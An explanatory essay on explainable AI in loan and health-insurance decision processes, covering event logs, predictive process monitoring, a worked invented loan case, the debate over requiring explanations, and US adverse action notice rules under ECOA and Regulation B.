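# Explainable AI in Business Processes: The Reasons Owed for Automated Healthcare and Financial Decisions

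## Automated case decisions and the records they leave

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. In business processes, the output often bears on a decision about a person, such as whether a bank lends to them or an insurer pays for their operation. A business process is the ordered steps an organisation follows to handle one kind of case, such as a loan application. Business process management is the practice of designing, running and improving those steps. Workflow software moves each case from one step to the next, and at some steps a statistical model now scores the case, chooses its route or decides it.

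Banks and health insurers both report using AI in case decisions. The European Banking Authority (2025) lists creditworthiness assessment and credit scoring among the uses of AI in EU banks. ECB Banking Supervision, the arm of the European Central Bank that oversees the euro area's largest banks, held workshops in 2025 with 13 banks that had reported using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. In the United States, 84% of the 93 insurers that regulators surveyed in 2025 said they used AI or machine learning. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that 68% of the companies selling individual major medical cover were using or exploring it for prior authorisation, the approval an insurer requires before treatment as a condition of payment. That figure includes companies that were only exploring it, so the share with a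 working system is probably lower.

### Event logs and traces

The software that processes a case records each step as an event. *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Dumas and colleagues, 2017) defines an event as having at least three fields: the activity, the time and the case number. Most systems store more. An event attribute, such as the employee who did the work, can change from one event to the next, while a case attribute, such as the size of the loan, stays the same throughout. The events of one case in order of time form its trace, and a collection of traces is an event log. Process mining is a family of techniques for analysing event logs, for instance to map the path that cases actually follow and compare it with the one the organisation planned.

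Here is a short log from an invented lender.

| Case | Activity | Time | Done by | Debt ratio | Months in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application submitted | 2 March, 09:10 | Applicant | 44% | 7 |
| 1 | Documents requested | 2 March, 15:30 | Clerk Ana | 44% | 7 |
| 1 | Documents received | 5 March, 11:00 | Applicant | 44% | 7 |
| 1 | Documents requested | 9 March, 10:15 | Clerk Ben | 44% | 7 |
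| 1 | Documents received | 11 March, 16:40 | Applicant | 44% | 7 |
| 1 | Risk scored | 11 March, 16:41 | Model | 44% | 7 |
| 1 | Application refused | 11 March, 16:42 | Workflow rule | 44% | 7 |
| 2 | Application submitted | 2 March, 10:05 | Applicant | 28% | 62 |
| 2 | Documents requested | 2 March, 15:50 | Clerk Ana | 28% | 62 |
| 2 | Documents received | 3 March, 09:20 | Applicant | 28% | 62 |
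| 2 | Risk scored | 3 March, 09:21 | Model | 28% | 62 |
| 2 | Offer sent | 3 March, 14:00 | Clerk Ben | 28% | 62 |

Case 1 has a trace of seven events. While the case was running, only a prefix of that trace existed. A trace ⟨e₁, …, eₙ⟩ has the prefix ⟨e₁, …, eₖ⟩ of length k. On the evening of 9 March, the lender had the prefix of length four.

A log like this records the order and timing of the work, but seldom the purpose of a step, and some steps leave no entry at all. *Guided Interaction Exploration in Artifact-centric Process Models* (2017) describes a Dutch lender's process in which an initial check either pre-accepts an application or declines it immediately. That check is missing from the log, so a reader sees the result without the step that produced it.

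### From a prefix to a prediction

Predictive process monitoring uses finished cases to forecast how a running case will continue. One common target is the outcome, a category such as "refused" or "offer sent". *Revisiting Predictive Process Monitoring in the Age of Foundation Models* (Fertig, Kirchdorfer and Sesterhenn, 2026) defines three others for a case that has reached event k. The next activity is the activity of event k+1, the next event time is the time between events k and k+1, and the remaining time is the time between event k and the last event of the case. For case 1 after its third event, the correct predictions are "Documents requested", 3 days 23 hours 15 minutes, and 6 days 5 hours 42 minutes. Managers can use remaining-time forecasts to move staff to cases that are about to miss a deadline, one of the uses considered in *Survey and cross-benchmark comparison of remaining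 time prediction methods* (Verenich, Dumas and colleagues, 2018).

To train the model, researchers first cut every finished trace into its prefixes, because the model will have to work on unfinished cases. Case 1 yields six unfinished prefixes and case 2 yields four. For outcome prediction, they then label each prefix with the final outcome of its case, as *Prescriptive Process Monitoring Under Resource Constraints* (2021) describes. Even the one-event prefix of case 1 is therefore labelled "refused". Long cases produce more prefixes than short ones and would influence the model too much, so many researchers limit prefixes to a maximum length, often about 20 events.

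A standard machine-learning model requires rows with a fixed number of columns, but prefixes vary in length, so each prefix must be encoded as a fixed-length row. Teinemaa and colleagues distinguish four encodings, which give the following for the first five events of case 1.

| Encoding | What enters the model | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Debt ratio 44%, 7 months in job | All the events |
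| Last state | "Documents received", by applicant | Every earlier event |
| Aggregation | Submitted 1, requested 2, received 2 | The order of events |
| Index | 1st submitted, 2nd requested, 3rd received, and so on, each with its attributes | Nothing, but the row lengthens with every event |

In practice, developers join the static columns to one of the other three sets. A fact that the chosen encoding drops cannot affect the prediction. The last-state encoding drops the lender's second request for documents as soon as the applicant answers it, while aggregation still counts two requests. The index encoding keeps the whole history, but it only works for prefixes of equal length, so the lender would need a separate model for each length.

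Developers then fit the model by ordinary supervised learning. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions on the training rows as close as possible to the labels. Developers usually measure closeness by squared error when the model predicts a time, and by the probability it gives the right answer when it predicts a category. They hold back the most recent cases to test the fitted model. When a new case arrives, the system encodes its prefix in the same way and the model returns a forecast.

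The models that predict the next step in a case range from a simple tally to large neural networks. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026) tests a tally that counts which activity most often followed the current one in past cases. In the sample log, "Risk scored" follows "Documents received" two times out of three, so the tally would always forecast "Risk scored" there and would miss the second request in case 1. The paper compares the tally with language models of up to four billion parameters, adapted to business-process data, on seven public logs. The language models clearly beat the tally on only two logs, both of which record loan applications. On one of those two, Fertig and colleagues found that a recurrent neural network trained on that log alone predicted the next activity correctly 78% of the time, against 64% for an adapted language model. More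 complicated models therefore seem to be worth using for loan processes, at least for forecasting the next step.

Default, a borrower's failure to repay, is a harder target to label because it happens after the application process has ended. The lender has to get the label from its repayment records much later, and only for loans it made. Case 1 ended in refusal, so the lender will never learn whether that applicant would have repaid.

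### Where the decision arises

A forecast affects a case only when a step in the workflow acts on it. The simplest such step applies a fixed rule, such as "refuse if the applicant is under 18". People at the lender wrote the rule in advance, and anyone who reads it can work out the reason for a decision.

When a decision uses a model score with a cut-off, the model returns a number and a rule compares it with a threshold. The number depends on the training data, but a person chose the threshold, usually by weighing bad loans against lost business. In case 1 the two steps appear as separate events, one minute apart.

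When a workflow reaches a human task, it places the case in an employee's work list and waits. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) classifies a step as manual whenever a human is the main actor, even if software supports the work. The label fairly describes who acts, but it doesn't show how much a score on the employee's screen influenced the decision.

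The step may also be performed by an AI agent, which is software that takes in information, decides what to do and does it without waiting for instructions. Dumas and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that checks a loan application for fraud by running several models and combining their results with knowledge of the field. In *Agentic Business Process Management*, Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026) distinguish this autonomy from automation, in which software executes predefined steps exactly as specified.

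Who performs a step is a separate question from whether people can understand how it works. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. A short formula can therefore be a black box if a vendor will not disclose it. *Interpretable and explainable machine learning methods for predictive process monitoring* (Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke, 2025) classifies deep neural networks, gradient boosting models and random forests as black boxes, and decision rules, logistic regression and single decision trees as models that people can read. The difference is one of degree. A patient reader could trace each decision tree in a random forest by hand, but there are too many trees to follow together. A single tree with thousands of branches would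 also be too large to follow.

### The loan case

Case 1 is the refused application, and its details are simple enough to set out in full. The lender's model estimates the risk of default from three yes-or-no facts:

- **A:** the applicant's debt ratio, meaning debt payments as a share of income, is above 40%.
- **B:** the applicant has been in the current job for under one year.
- **C:** the lender asked a second time for documents.

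The workflow refuses any application with an estimated risk above 0.45.

| Facts that hold | Estimated risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | Approve |
| A | 0.30 | Approve |
| B | 0.20 | Approve |
| C | 0.20 | Approve |
| A and B | 0.50 | Refuse |
| A and C | 0.40 | Approve |
| B and C | 0.30 | Approve |
| A, B and C | 0.70 | Refuse |

All three facts hold for this applicant, so the model returns 0.70 and the workflow refuses.

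Together, the three facts raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Alone, A raises it by 0.20 from a starting value of 0.10, and B and C raise it by 0.10 each. If these increases added up, an applicant with all three would score 0.50, but the model gives 0.70. Half of the extra 0.20 appears when A and B occur together, and the other half when C joins them. Neural networks and tree-based models routinely learn such combinations.

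Suppose the lender bought the model from a vendor and can only submit cases and receive scores. The model is then a black box in Rudin's sense of a secret function, even though a table of eight rows describes its entire behaviour. Because the model uses only three yes-or-no facts, the lender could recover the table by submitting eight made-up cases, but a model that used 30 such facts would require more than a billion.

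Facts A and B describe the applicant's finances and employment, while fact C is an event in the lender's own process. It enters the model through the count of "Documents requested" events, and it became true on 9 March, when Ben sent the second request. With the same debts and the same job, the case would have scored 0.50 the day before and 0.70 the day after.

C may still help predict default, since people in financial trouble may find it harder to produce their papers. But a second request can equally result from an unclear first letter or a mislaid scan. The log records that two different clerks sent the requests, but not why the second was sent.

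Real lenders' logs contain the same kind of step. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) describes how staff at one Dutch institution telephone applicants for missing information they need to assess applications. *The Interplay Between High-Level Problems and The Process Instances* (2023) analyses 31,509 loan applications from a process with such calls. Some cases went through the calling step while employees with a high workload were passing work on incomplete files to one another. Of these, 21% ended without a loan, against 15% of the other cases that took the same steps. This is a correlation, and the cases without a loan include customers who cancelled by choice, but it suggests that events around missing documents can reflect the office's workload as well as the applicant's characteristics.

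### A hospital's request for approval

In prior authorisation, a hospital and an insurer each handle part of the same case. For example, a doctor orders radiotherapy for a patient with cancer. Hospital staff identify the patient's insurer, gather the diagnosis, the stage of the disease and the planned dose, and submit a request. The insurer asks for a missing report, the hospital sends it, and the insurer refuses the request. *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience* (Chen, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same sequence at an American hospital group, where a request often takes several rounds of messages.

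Both hospitals and insurers can use software in prior authorization. The hospitals that Chen and colleagues studied use a rule-based program, with no AI, that compares the patient's data with the insurer's criteria and forecasts whether the insurer will approve the request. For insurers, Bair (2026) describes in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* how algorithms can extract facts from the documents, pick out requests for closer scrutiny and flag missing items before a clinician makes the final determination. Bair argues that such a system can become the real gatekeeper because of its speed and scale and because reviewers depend on its output. Bair offers this as a warning about a new Medicare programme and does not measure the programme's effects.

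The request for the missing report corresponds to fact C. It is part of the insurer's handling of the case and has no bearing on how ill the patient is. The records are also harder to piece together than the lender's, because each organisation logs its own steps. In the hospitals Chen and colleagues studied, a refusal appeared in the medical record as a task to contact the insurer. Any sorting or flagging the insurer's software had already done would be in the insurer's log, if it was recorded at all.

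## What an explanation is and who asks for one

An applicant, a clerk and an auditor can all ask why case 1 was refused, and the right answer for one may be useless to the others. The word "explanation" covers at least three kinds of answer, which don't always agree.

### Three answers to one question

An account of the model states which inputs moved the score. For case 1, these were the applicant's high debt ratio, the short time in the job and the second request for documents. Anyone with the eight-row table can also see that the score would have been 0.30 instead of 0.70 without the high debt ratio.

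An account of the process explains why the case took the path it did. Case 1 ended a minute after scoring because the workflow refuses every application that scores above 0.45 without human review. People at the lender chose that cut-off and the lack of review, and neither choice is part of the model. A full account would also include why Ben asked for documents a second time, which perhaps only Ben knows.

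A ground is a reason that justifies the decision under law, policy or medical criteria. Suppose the lender's credit policy rules out loans to people who spend more than 40% of their income on debt and have been in their job for under a year. Facts A and B are then a ground for refusing case 1. An outsider could check them against the policy without knowing that the lender uses a model.

Accounts of the model and the process describe what caused a decision. A ground concerns whether the decision was right, so it can hold even if it had no influence on the decision. Faithfulness, meaning how closely a stated reason matches what produced the decision, is therefore a separate question from whether the reason is a good one.

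*XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda for explaining business processes that run with little human involvement, treats faithfulness and stability as technical qualities of an explanation. Stability means that similar cases should get similar explanations. Usefulness to the recipient belongs to a separate group, because people can find an unfaithful explanation helpful or a faithful one confusing.

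An explanation can be faithful in what it states and still leave out much of what the model computes. For example, the statement that case 1 would have scored 0.30 without the high debt ratio is correct, but it describes only two of the table's eight rows. Rudin argued that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and make the model unnecessary, but this is true only of an explanation that covers everything the model computes.

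Many post-hoc explanations approximate the model, so they can be wrong about it as well as incomplete. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) accept this in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* but still defend such explanations. They argue that human experts' explanations often fail to match how the experts reached their judgments, and people rely on them all the same. This defence is reasonable when the aim is a rough understanding of a system, but much weaker when a lender is telling an applicant why it refused them.

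### Where the answers come apart

Suppose the lender's policy also allows it to refuse anyone who has lived at their current address for less than a year, and this applicant moved recently. The model never receives the address. The lender could give any of four reasons.

| Reason given | Did it move the score? | Does it justify the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| High debt ratio and short time in the job | Yes | Yes |
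| Second request for documents | Yes | No |
| Short time at the current address | No | Yes |
| "Most applicants with your score default" | It restates the score | Only if the policy accepts the score itself as a standard |

The second request raised the score, so a faithful account of the model has to include it. But it isn't a ground for refusing the loan, because it is something the lender did. If the applicant had failed to send the papers, that could justify a refusal, since the lender could not check the applicant's income. Some might argue that a lender may use any fact that helps predict default, including a second request. Predictive value gives the lender a motive for keeping fact C in the model, but it doesn't give the applicant a reason to accept the result. Few lenders would write into their policy that being asked twice counts against a borrower.

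In case 1 the second request did not change the outcome, because the score without it, 0.50, is also above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.60, an applicant with facts A and B would get the loan, but an otherwise identical applicant whose scan a clerk had mislaid would not.

The address is the opposite case, a valid ground for refusal that played no part in the decision. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who rejects a plan to improve the organisation's technical systems and cites a lack of money. The money really is lacking, so the justification is good, but the manager is actually worried about how the change would affect their own job and would reject the plan even if there were money. In the same way, an applicant who is told that the address was the reason might wait a year, reapply with equally high debts and a newly started job, and be refused again.

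Babic and Cohen (2023) see this as a general fault of post-hoc explanation and call its methods "insincere-by-design". The label fits methods that produce a plausible story about a model without access to its workings, but it fits less well when a method computes something true, as one using the eight made-up cases would for this lender.

The last row of the table is the hardest to judge. Suppose a model has 300 inputs, and 70 of every 100 past borrowers it scored at 0.70 defaulted. This applicant's score of 0.70 is the sum of hundreds of tiny effects, none of which anyone would offer as a reason. The lender has good evidence for trusting the score, but the applicant can dispute little except errors in the data. Whether the score alone can be a ground depends on the lender's rules and the law. Writing about medicine, Grote compares reliance on proven accuracy, post-hoc explanation, and models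 that are readable by design, and considers the last the most promising.

### Who asks, and what they need

Fettke and colleagues call the person or system that gives an explanation the explainer and the recipient the explainee. They list five groups of human explainees with different needs. The last column here applies their list to case 1.

| Explainee | What they need | What would answer them in case 1 |
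|---|---|---|
| End user, such as a loan applicant | To understand a decision about them | The ground, provided it also drove the decision |
| Process participant, such as a clerk verifying loans | To know what to do next and why | Which document is missing and what it is for |
| Process manager | To monitor performance and move staff | How often files need a second request, and in which team |
| Business analyst | To find bottlenecks and test the rules | Whether the 0.45 cut-off and the second request serve a purpose |
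| Compliance officer or auditor | To check traceability, legality and policy | The data, score, cut-off and times, next to the policy |

The applicant needs the ground for the decision to be the same as its cause. The clerk and the manager need only an account of the process to do their work. The auditor needs all three answers, because an audit compares what happened with what the policy allows.

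The list understates what applicants need, because people who have been denied a loan or a treatment usually also want to know whether they can change the result. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. An earlier framework by Mehdiyev and Fettke (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Process Mining*, includes two groups that the list doesn't name. These are regulators, who are mainly interested in compliance and fairness, and the people whose data trained the model. In lending, the second group is past borrowers, who may want to know what the lender did with their repayment records.

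One person can also be both explainer and explainee. When an insurer refuses to pay for radiotherapy, the doctor needs the reason in medical terms to respond to the refusal, and then has to explain it to the patient. Software can also fill either role. An AI agent may explain its score to an employee, and another agent may use that explanation to correct its own work without asking for help. But software can only explain what it has data about, so in case 1 only Ben can explain the second request.

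Fettke and colleagues also sort explanations by what they explain. A question can concern one case, the design of the whole process, an AI component, or the limits within which a system may act alone, such as "Why can the AI act without a human in the loop?" They classify the question of why the process rejected a loan application as "outcome justification", which they define as why a specific result occurred. This definition does not distinguish what caused the result from what justifies it. A lender that followed it could tell every refused applicant "your score was 0.70" and consider the question answered.

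People need explanations at different times. The person who approves the model wants to know before launch whether it uses second requests. A clerk needs an explanation while the case is open, and an applicant needs one after it closes.

### The case for requiring explanations

Fettke and colleagues name five concerns about automated processes that explanations should address: trust, debugging, accountability, bias and compliance. Each supports the same argument, that organisations should have to provide explanations because someone has a legitimate need, an explanation is necessary to meet it, and existing methods can supply one. Critics mostly accept the need but dispute that explanations are necessary to meet it or that existing methods can supply them. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of 34 publications, found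 no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and no trend towards one over time.

A clear rationale may help customers and staff trust decisions they would otherwise hesitate to rely on, but an uninformative rationale can also increase trust. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, describe a 1978 experiment in which people asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. Others were more willing to let them in if they gave a reason, even if the reason was only that they had to make copies. Hatherley and colleagues report a similar finding for software, where explanations that contained no information produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones.

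Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam regard explainable AI in healthcare as a "false hope". As Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) report their argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, explanations can help people study a model in general, but a user often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible, and falls back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues reply that this mostly concerns images. When software highlights part of a scan, a doctor may recognise a kidney there, but can't know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Health records, however, have inputs with clear meanings, such as body mass index or blood glucose, so a doctor can judge whether they should matter.

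Evidence from imaging supports the worry. Rajpurkar, who worked on a heat map study that Harvard Catalyst describes, said the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". The reply about records also works well for the loan model's debt ratio and time in the job, but less well for the second request, because the log doesn't show whether the applicant or the lender caused that request.

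Appropriate reliance is a better aim than trust. It means following a model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which heat maps helped radiologists do this, so explanations can help at least sometimes.

People who can't see how a system works may struggle to debug it. Researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The most accurate, a neural network, rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true in the records, because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have endangered those patients. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

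The main objection comes from those who put accuracy first. The review of 34 publications names the philosopher Alex John London as the figurehead of this side. Medicine has often worked without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have also been misled by convincing explanations. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials disproved it. On this view, developers should test a model thoroughly for one specific task and restrict it to that use. The pneumonia model accurately predicted the chance of death under normal care, and the mistake would have been to use it for a different question.

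Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations cannot replace trials, but see no need to choose between the two. Developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before an expensive trial. They also question the comparison with drugs, since AI may be more like a radiography machine, which only specialists are allowed to operate because the operator has to know how it can fail. A simple model isn't always less accurate than a complex one.

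The argument from accuracy is even weaker outside medicine. A lender cannot directly check whether its refusals were correct, because it has no repayment records for the people it refused. An insurer's refusal often applies criteria rather than making a forecast. It is correct if the treatment fails those criteria, so nobody can measure its accuracy without first stating the grounds. Accuracy tests would not flag the second request as a fault either, because it may well improve the predictions.

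Explanations support accountability, because it is hard to assign responsibility or correct a fault if nobody can say why a process went wrong. Zerilli and colleagues object that demanding explanations can hold machines to a standard nobody applies to people. An applicant's clothes may sway a loan officer, who then gives other reasons and perhaps believes them. Judges give reasons, but appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility. Young (2022) reports a related argument by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions.

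Zerilli and colleagues favour a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they object to the kind of explanation some regulators seem to want. They think an explanation should give the sort of reasons people give each other, such as how much each factor counted, and that descriptions of the software's internal calculations would rarely help. They accept that a stricter standard could be fair if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

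Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may be as transparent as people but denies that this settles the matter. Humans are all opaque in roughly the same way, and people have long experience of it. AI systems differ from one another and change quickly, so their hidden processes can go wrong in unfamiliar ways. One of Hill's examples, an AI that destroys humanity while pursuing its instructions, has less bearing on credit scoring than the other, which concerns discrimination. Human prejudice takes predictable forms, but software may disadvantage a group in new ways that nobody recognises as prejudice.

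It also seems fair to ask more of software because it is easier to check whether a model's reasons are faithful than whether a person's are. A lender can submit case 1 again with one fact changed and see what happens to the score. It can't do the same with a loan officer, who remembers the file. This argument is weaker for a model with hundreds of inputs, where nobody can try every combination.

**Detecting bias.** Automated processes can reproduce unfair patterns in their data, and explanations might reveal them. A sceptic can answer that an auditor need only count refusals by group to find them. An explanation of a single case cannot show a pattern across thousands, and Hatherley and colleagues note that explanation methods can themselves be biased. Cinà and colleagues add that people can deliberately fool some of these methods.

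Counting is the better way to find a gap, but it doesn't show where the gap comes from. Suppose clerks send more second requests to applicants with foreign documents, and the lender uses the higher cut-off of 0.60. Some of those applicants would then be refused loans that others with the same finances receive. The lender could find the difference by counting and trace it to fact C by explaining the model, but only an explanation of the process would lead it to the clerks. Most explainable AI methods explain only the model. Fettke and colleagues say one of the main limitations of these methods is that they don't reflect how one activity in a process causes another.

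**Compliance.** TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a German guide for companies, lists loan applications and insurance claims among the tasks where firms must be able to justify decisions because the financial or legal consequences are direct. Several critics doubt that explanation methods can provide this justification. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) describes the techniques as often too complex, uncertain or restricted for the conditions of law and policy. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) see a persistent gap between a meaningful legal right to explanation and what machine learning can deliver. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) warn of a *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

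Cinà and colleagues respond with a softer rule, under which regulators could allow explanation techniques without prescribing any and ask developers to justify their choice. Hatherley and colleagues would add information about the institution behind the system, such as who designed it, how they tried to avoid bias and how reliable it has proved. Both proposals would give an auditor more information, but the grounds for refusing case 1 would still have to come from the lender's policy and the law that governs it.

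## The reasons owed to a refused borrower

An American lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the actual reasons for the refusal. In the European Union, the main right to an explanation comes from data protection law. It covers decisions that software makes with little or no human involvement, and the applicant usually has to ask for the explanation. In both places, other rules, such as those against discrimination, determine which reasons a lender may act on.

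### The American notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars US lenders from discriminating by race, sex, national origin, age and several other characteristics. Congress added a duty to give reasons in 1976. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a Federal Reserve guide for lenders, quotes the Senate report on the change. According to the report, having to explain decisions makes lenders less likely to discriminate, and the reasons show applicants where their finances fall short. Its examples of useful reasons included a recent change of job and an "already over-extended financial situation", which are very close to facts A and B in case 1.

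Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender to send an adverse action notice when it refuses credit or worsens the terms of an existing account (section 1002.9). For a new application, the lender has 30 days to send the notice after it receives all the information it normally considers. In case 1 the last documents arrived on 11 March, so the lender must send the notice by 10 April. The lender can give its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that they may ask for them. If the notice only mentions this right, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender then has 30 days to reply, so an applicant who is slow to ask could wait about four months for the reasons.

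A lender may also offer different terms, such as a shorter loan. It must send this counteroffer within the same 30 days. If the applicant doesn't accept within 90 days, the lender must then send an adverse action notice, unless it combined that notice with the counteroffer.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, publishes an official commentary on these rules. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender used a scoring system, it may cite only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any principal reason. It must name a factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB doubts that more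 than four would help.

These rules settle most of what the lender could tell the applicant in case 1. It could not cite the short time at the current address, which is a valid ground under its policy, because the model never scored it. It also could not say only that the applicant's score was too high, since failing to reach a qualifying score is an insufficient reason under Regulation B. It could cite the debt ratio and the short time in the job. The second request for documents doesn't justify a refusal, but the lender would still have to disclose it if it was a principal reason.

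US law therefore requires lenders to give their actual reasons for a decision, though this provision doesn't require those reasons to be good ones. This follows from the aim of deterring discrimination, because lenders who could pick any valid ground afterwards could hide an illegal reason behind a legal one.

The CFPB also supplies sample forms with a checklist of common reasons. The checklist has wording for fact A ("Excessive obligations in relation to income") and fact B ("Length of employment"), but none for fact C. The nearest item, "Credit application incomplete", would be false because the applicant had sent everything by 11 March, and a lender with enough information to decide is not allowed to give incompleteness as the reason. The lender would have to write its own entry, such as "number of times we asked you for documents". Few lenders would want to send that to a customer, and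 having to write it might persuade some to remove the factor from the model.

### Choosing the principal reasons

The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable methods for selecting reasons from a credit scoring system. Both assume a scorecard, which gives the applicant points for each factor and adds them up. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, in the first method, or for all applicants, in the second. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. Here is an invented scorecard on which more points are better.

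| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 10 | 25 | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| Time in job | 5 | 15 | 10 | 27 | 22 |
| Document requests | 10 | 14 | 4 | 16 | 6 |

The first method puts the debt ratio first and the second puts time in the job first. With three factors, the difference hardly matters because the lender can list them all. With 30 factors and room for only four, two lenders could send the same applicant different reasons and both comply.

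The model in case 1 isn't a scorecard, because the amount each fact adds depends on which of the others hold. The commentary accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but a lender can't easily check similarity when it can't apply either one. The lender would first have to divide the 0.70 among the three facts, which is what feature attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME are designed to do.

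Another approach is to ask which facts the refusal depended on. Removing either A or B would have led to an approval, while removing C would not have. By this test C was not a principal reason, although it added 0.20 to the score. The commentary doesn't specify which approach is correct, so the lender's safest course is to list all three.

A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant in case 1 might therefore read "debt ratio" and "length of employment" without learning that the limits are 40% and one year. At a 2020 CFPB event on improving these notices, some participants proposed telling applicants how they could improve their chances, which Regulation B doesn't require.

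### Which step refused the loan

The commentary also requires the reasons to come from the step in the process that produced the refusal. If a fixed rule rejects an applicant automatically, for instance because of a bankruptcy, the lender must name that factor. If the applicant fails at scoring, the reasons must come from the score. If they pass scoring and a clerk then refuses them, the reasons must come from what the clerk reviewed, even if the model scored some of the same facts.

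Suppose the lender in case 1 sends applications that score between 0.45 and 0.60 to Ana instead of refusing them immediately. An applicant with facts A and B scores 0.50, and Ana refuses the loan after reading the payslips. Since the model neither approved nor refused the loan, the notice must draw on both the score and Ana's review. The lender can write an accurate notice only if its event log shows which step ended the case and somebody recorded what Ana considered. Lenders must keep written or recorded information about a consumer application for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. For business credit, the period is generally 12 months.

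When a lender relies on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires it to disclose the credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered that score, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about the applicant. This list doesn't replace the reasons for the refusal. An applicant's credit score might be low because of late card payments, while the lender refused the loan because of the applicant's debt ratio.

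An applicant's rights under that Act also depend on where a record came from, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes for rental histories. If a lender refuses credit because of a report from a consumer reporting agency, the applicant learns which agency supplied it and can dispute errors with that agency. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* lists information from other third parties as a separate trigger for a notice. The applicant can then ask about the nature of that information. The start date behind fact B could come from either kind of source, a commercial employment database or the employer itself.

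### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB stated in Circular 2022-03 that a lender must give reasons even if its model is too complex for it to explain. ABA Banking Journal (2022) quotes the agency's statement that lenders cannot justify breaking the rules on the grounds that their technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand".

A second circular, 2023-03, published in the Federal Register as CFPB (2024), warned lenders against ticking the closest item on the sample forms' checklist when the real reason is missing from it. If an algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted income. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague as well, and the lender would likely have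 to mention the type of shop, its location or the goods. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had cut credit limits partly because customers used pawn shops and night clubs.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other documents, all listed on its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the Act, which only Congress can change. The bureau had described the circulars as general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements. The official commentary on Regulation B, which remains in place, requires that reasons accurately describe the factors scored and makes no exception for complex models.

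Lenders lost the worked examples, and other enforcers lost the CFPB's stated interpretation of the rule. A lender could now argue more freely that "insufficient projected income" is specific enough for a refusal based on a profession. That argument looks weak, because the lender would be naming something other than the profession the model scored, but a court would have to reject it case by case. State attorneys general, the banking regulators and the Federal Trade Commission can still act, and applicants can sue.

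### The 2026 amendment to Regulation B

The rules on discrimination changed more than the rules on notices. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule amending Regulation B, effective 21 July. According to Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026), a law firm's summary, the rule ends liability for disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for such a programme.

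The change to Regulation B that matters most for automated decisions is the removal of liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others. Under the old version, such a practice could be illegal without any intent to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice could not meet as well. The amended version covers only deliberate discrimination, including the use of a neutral criterion that the lender intends as a stand-in for a protected characteristic.

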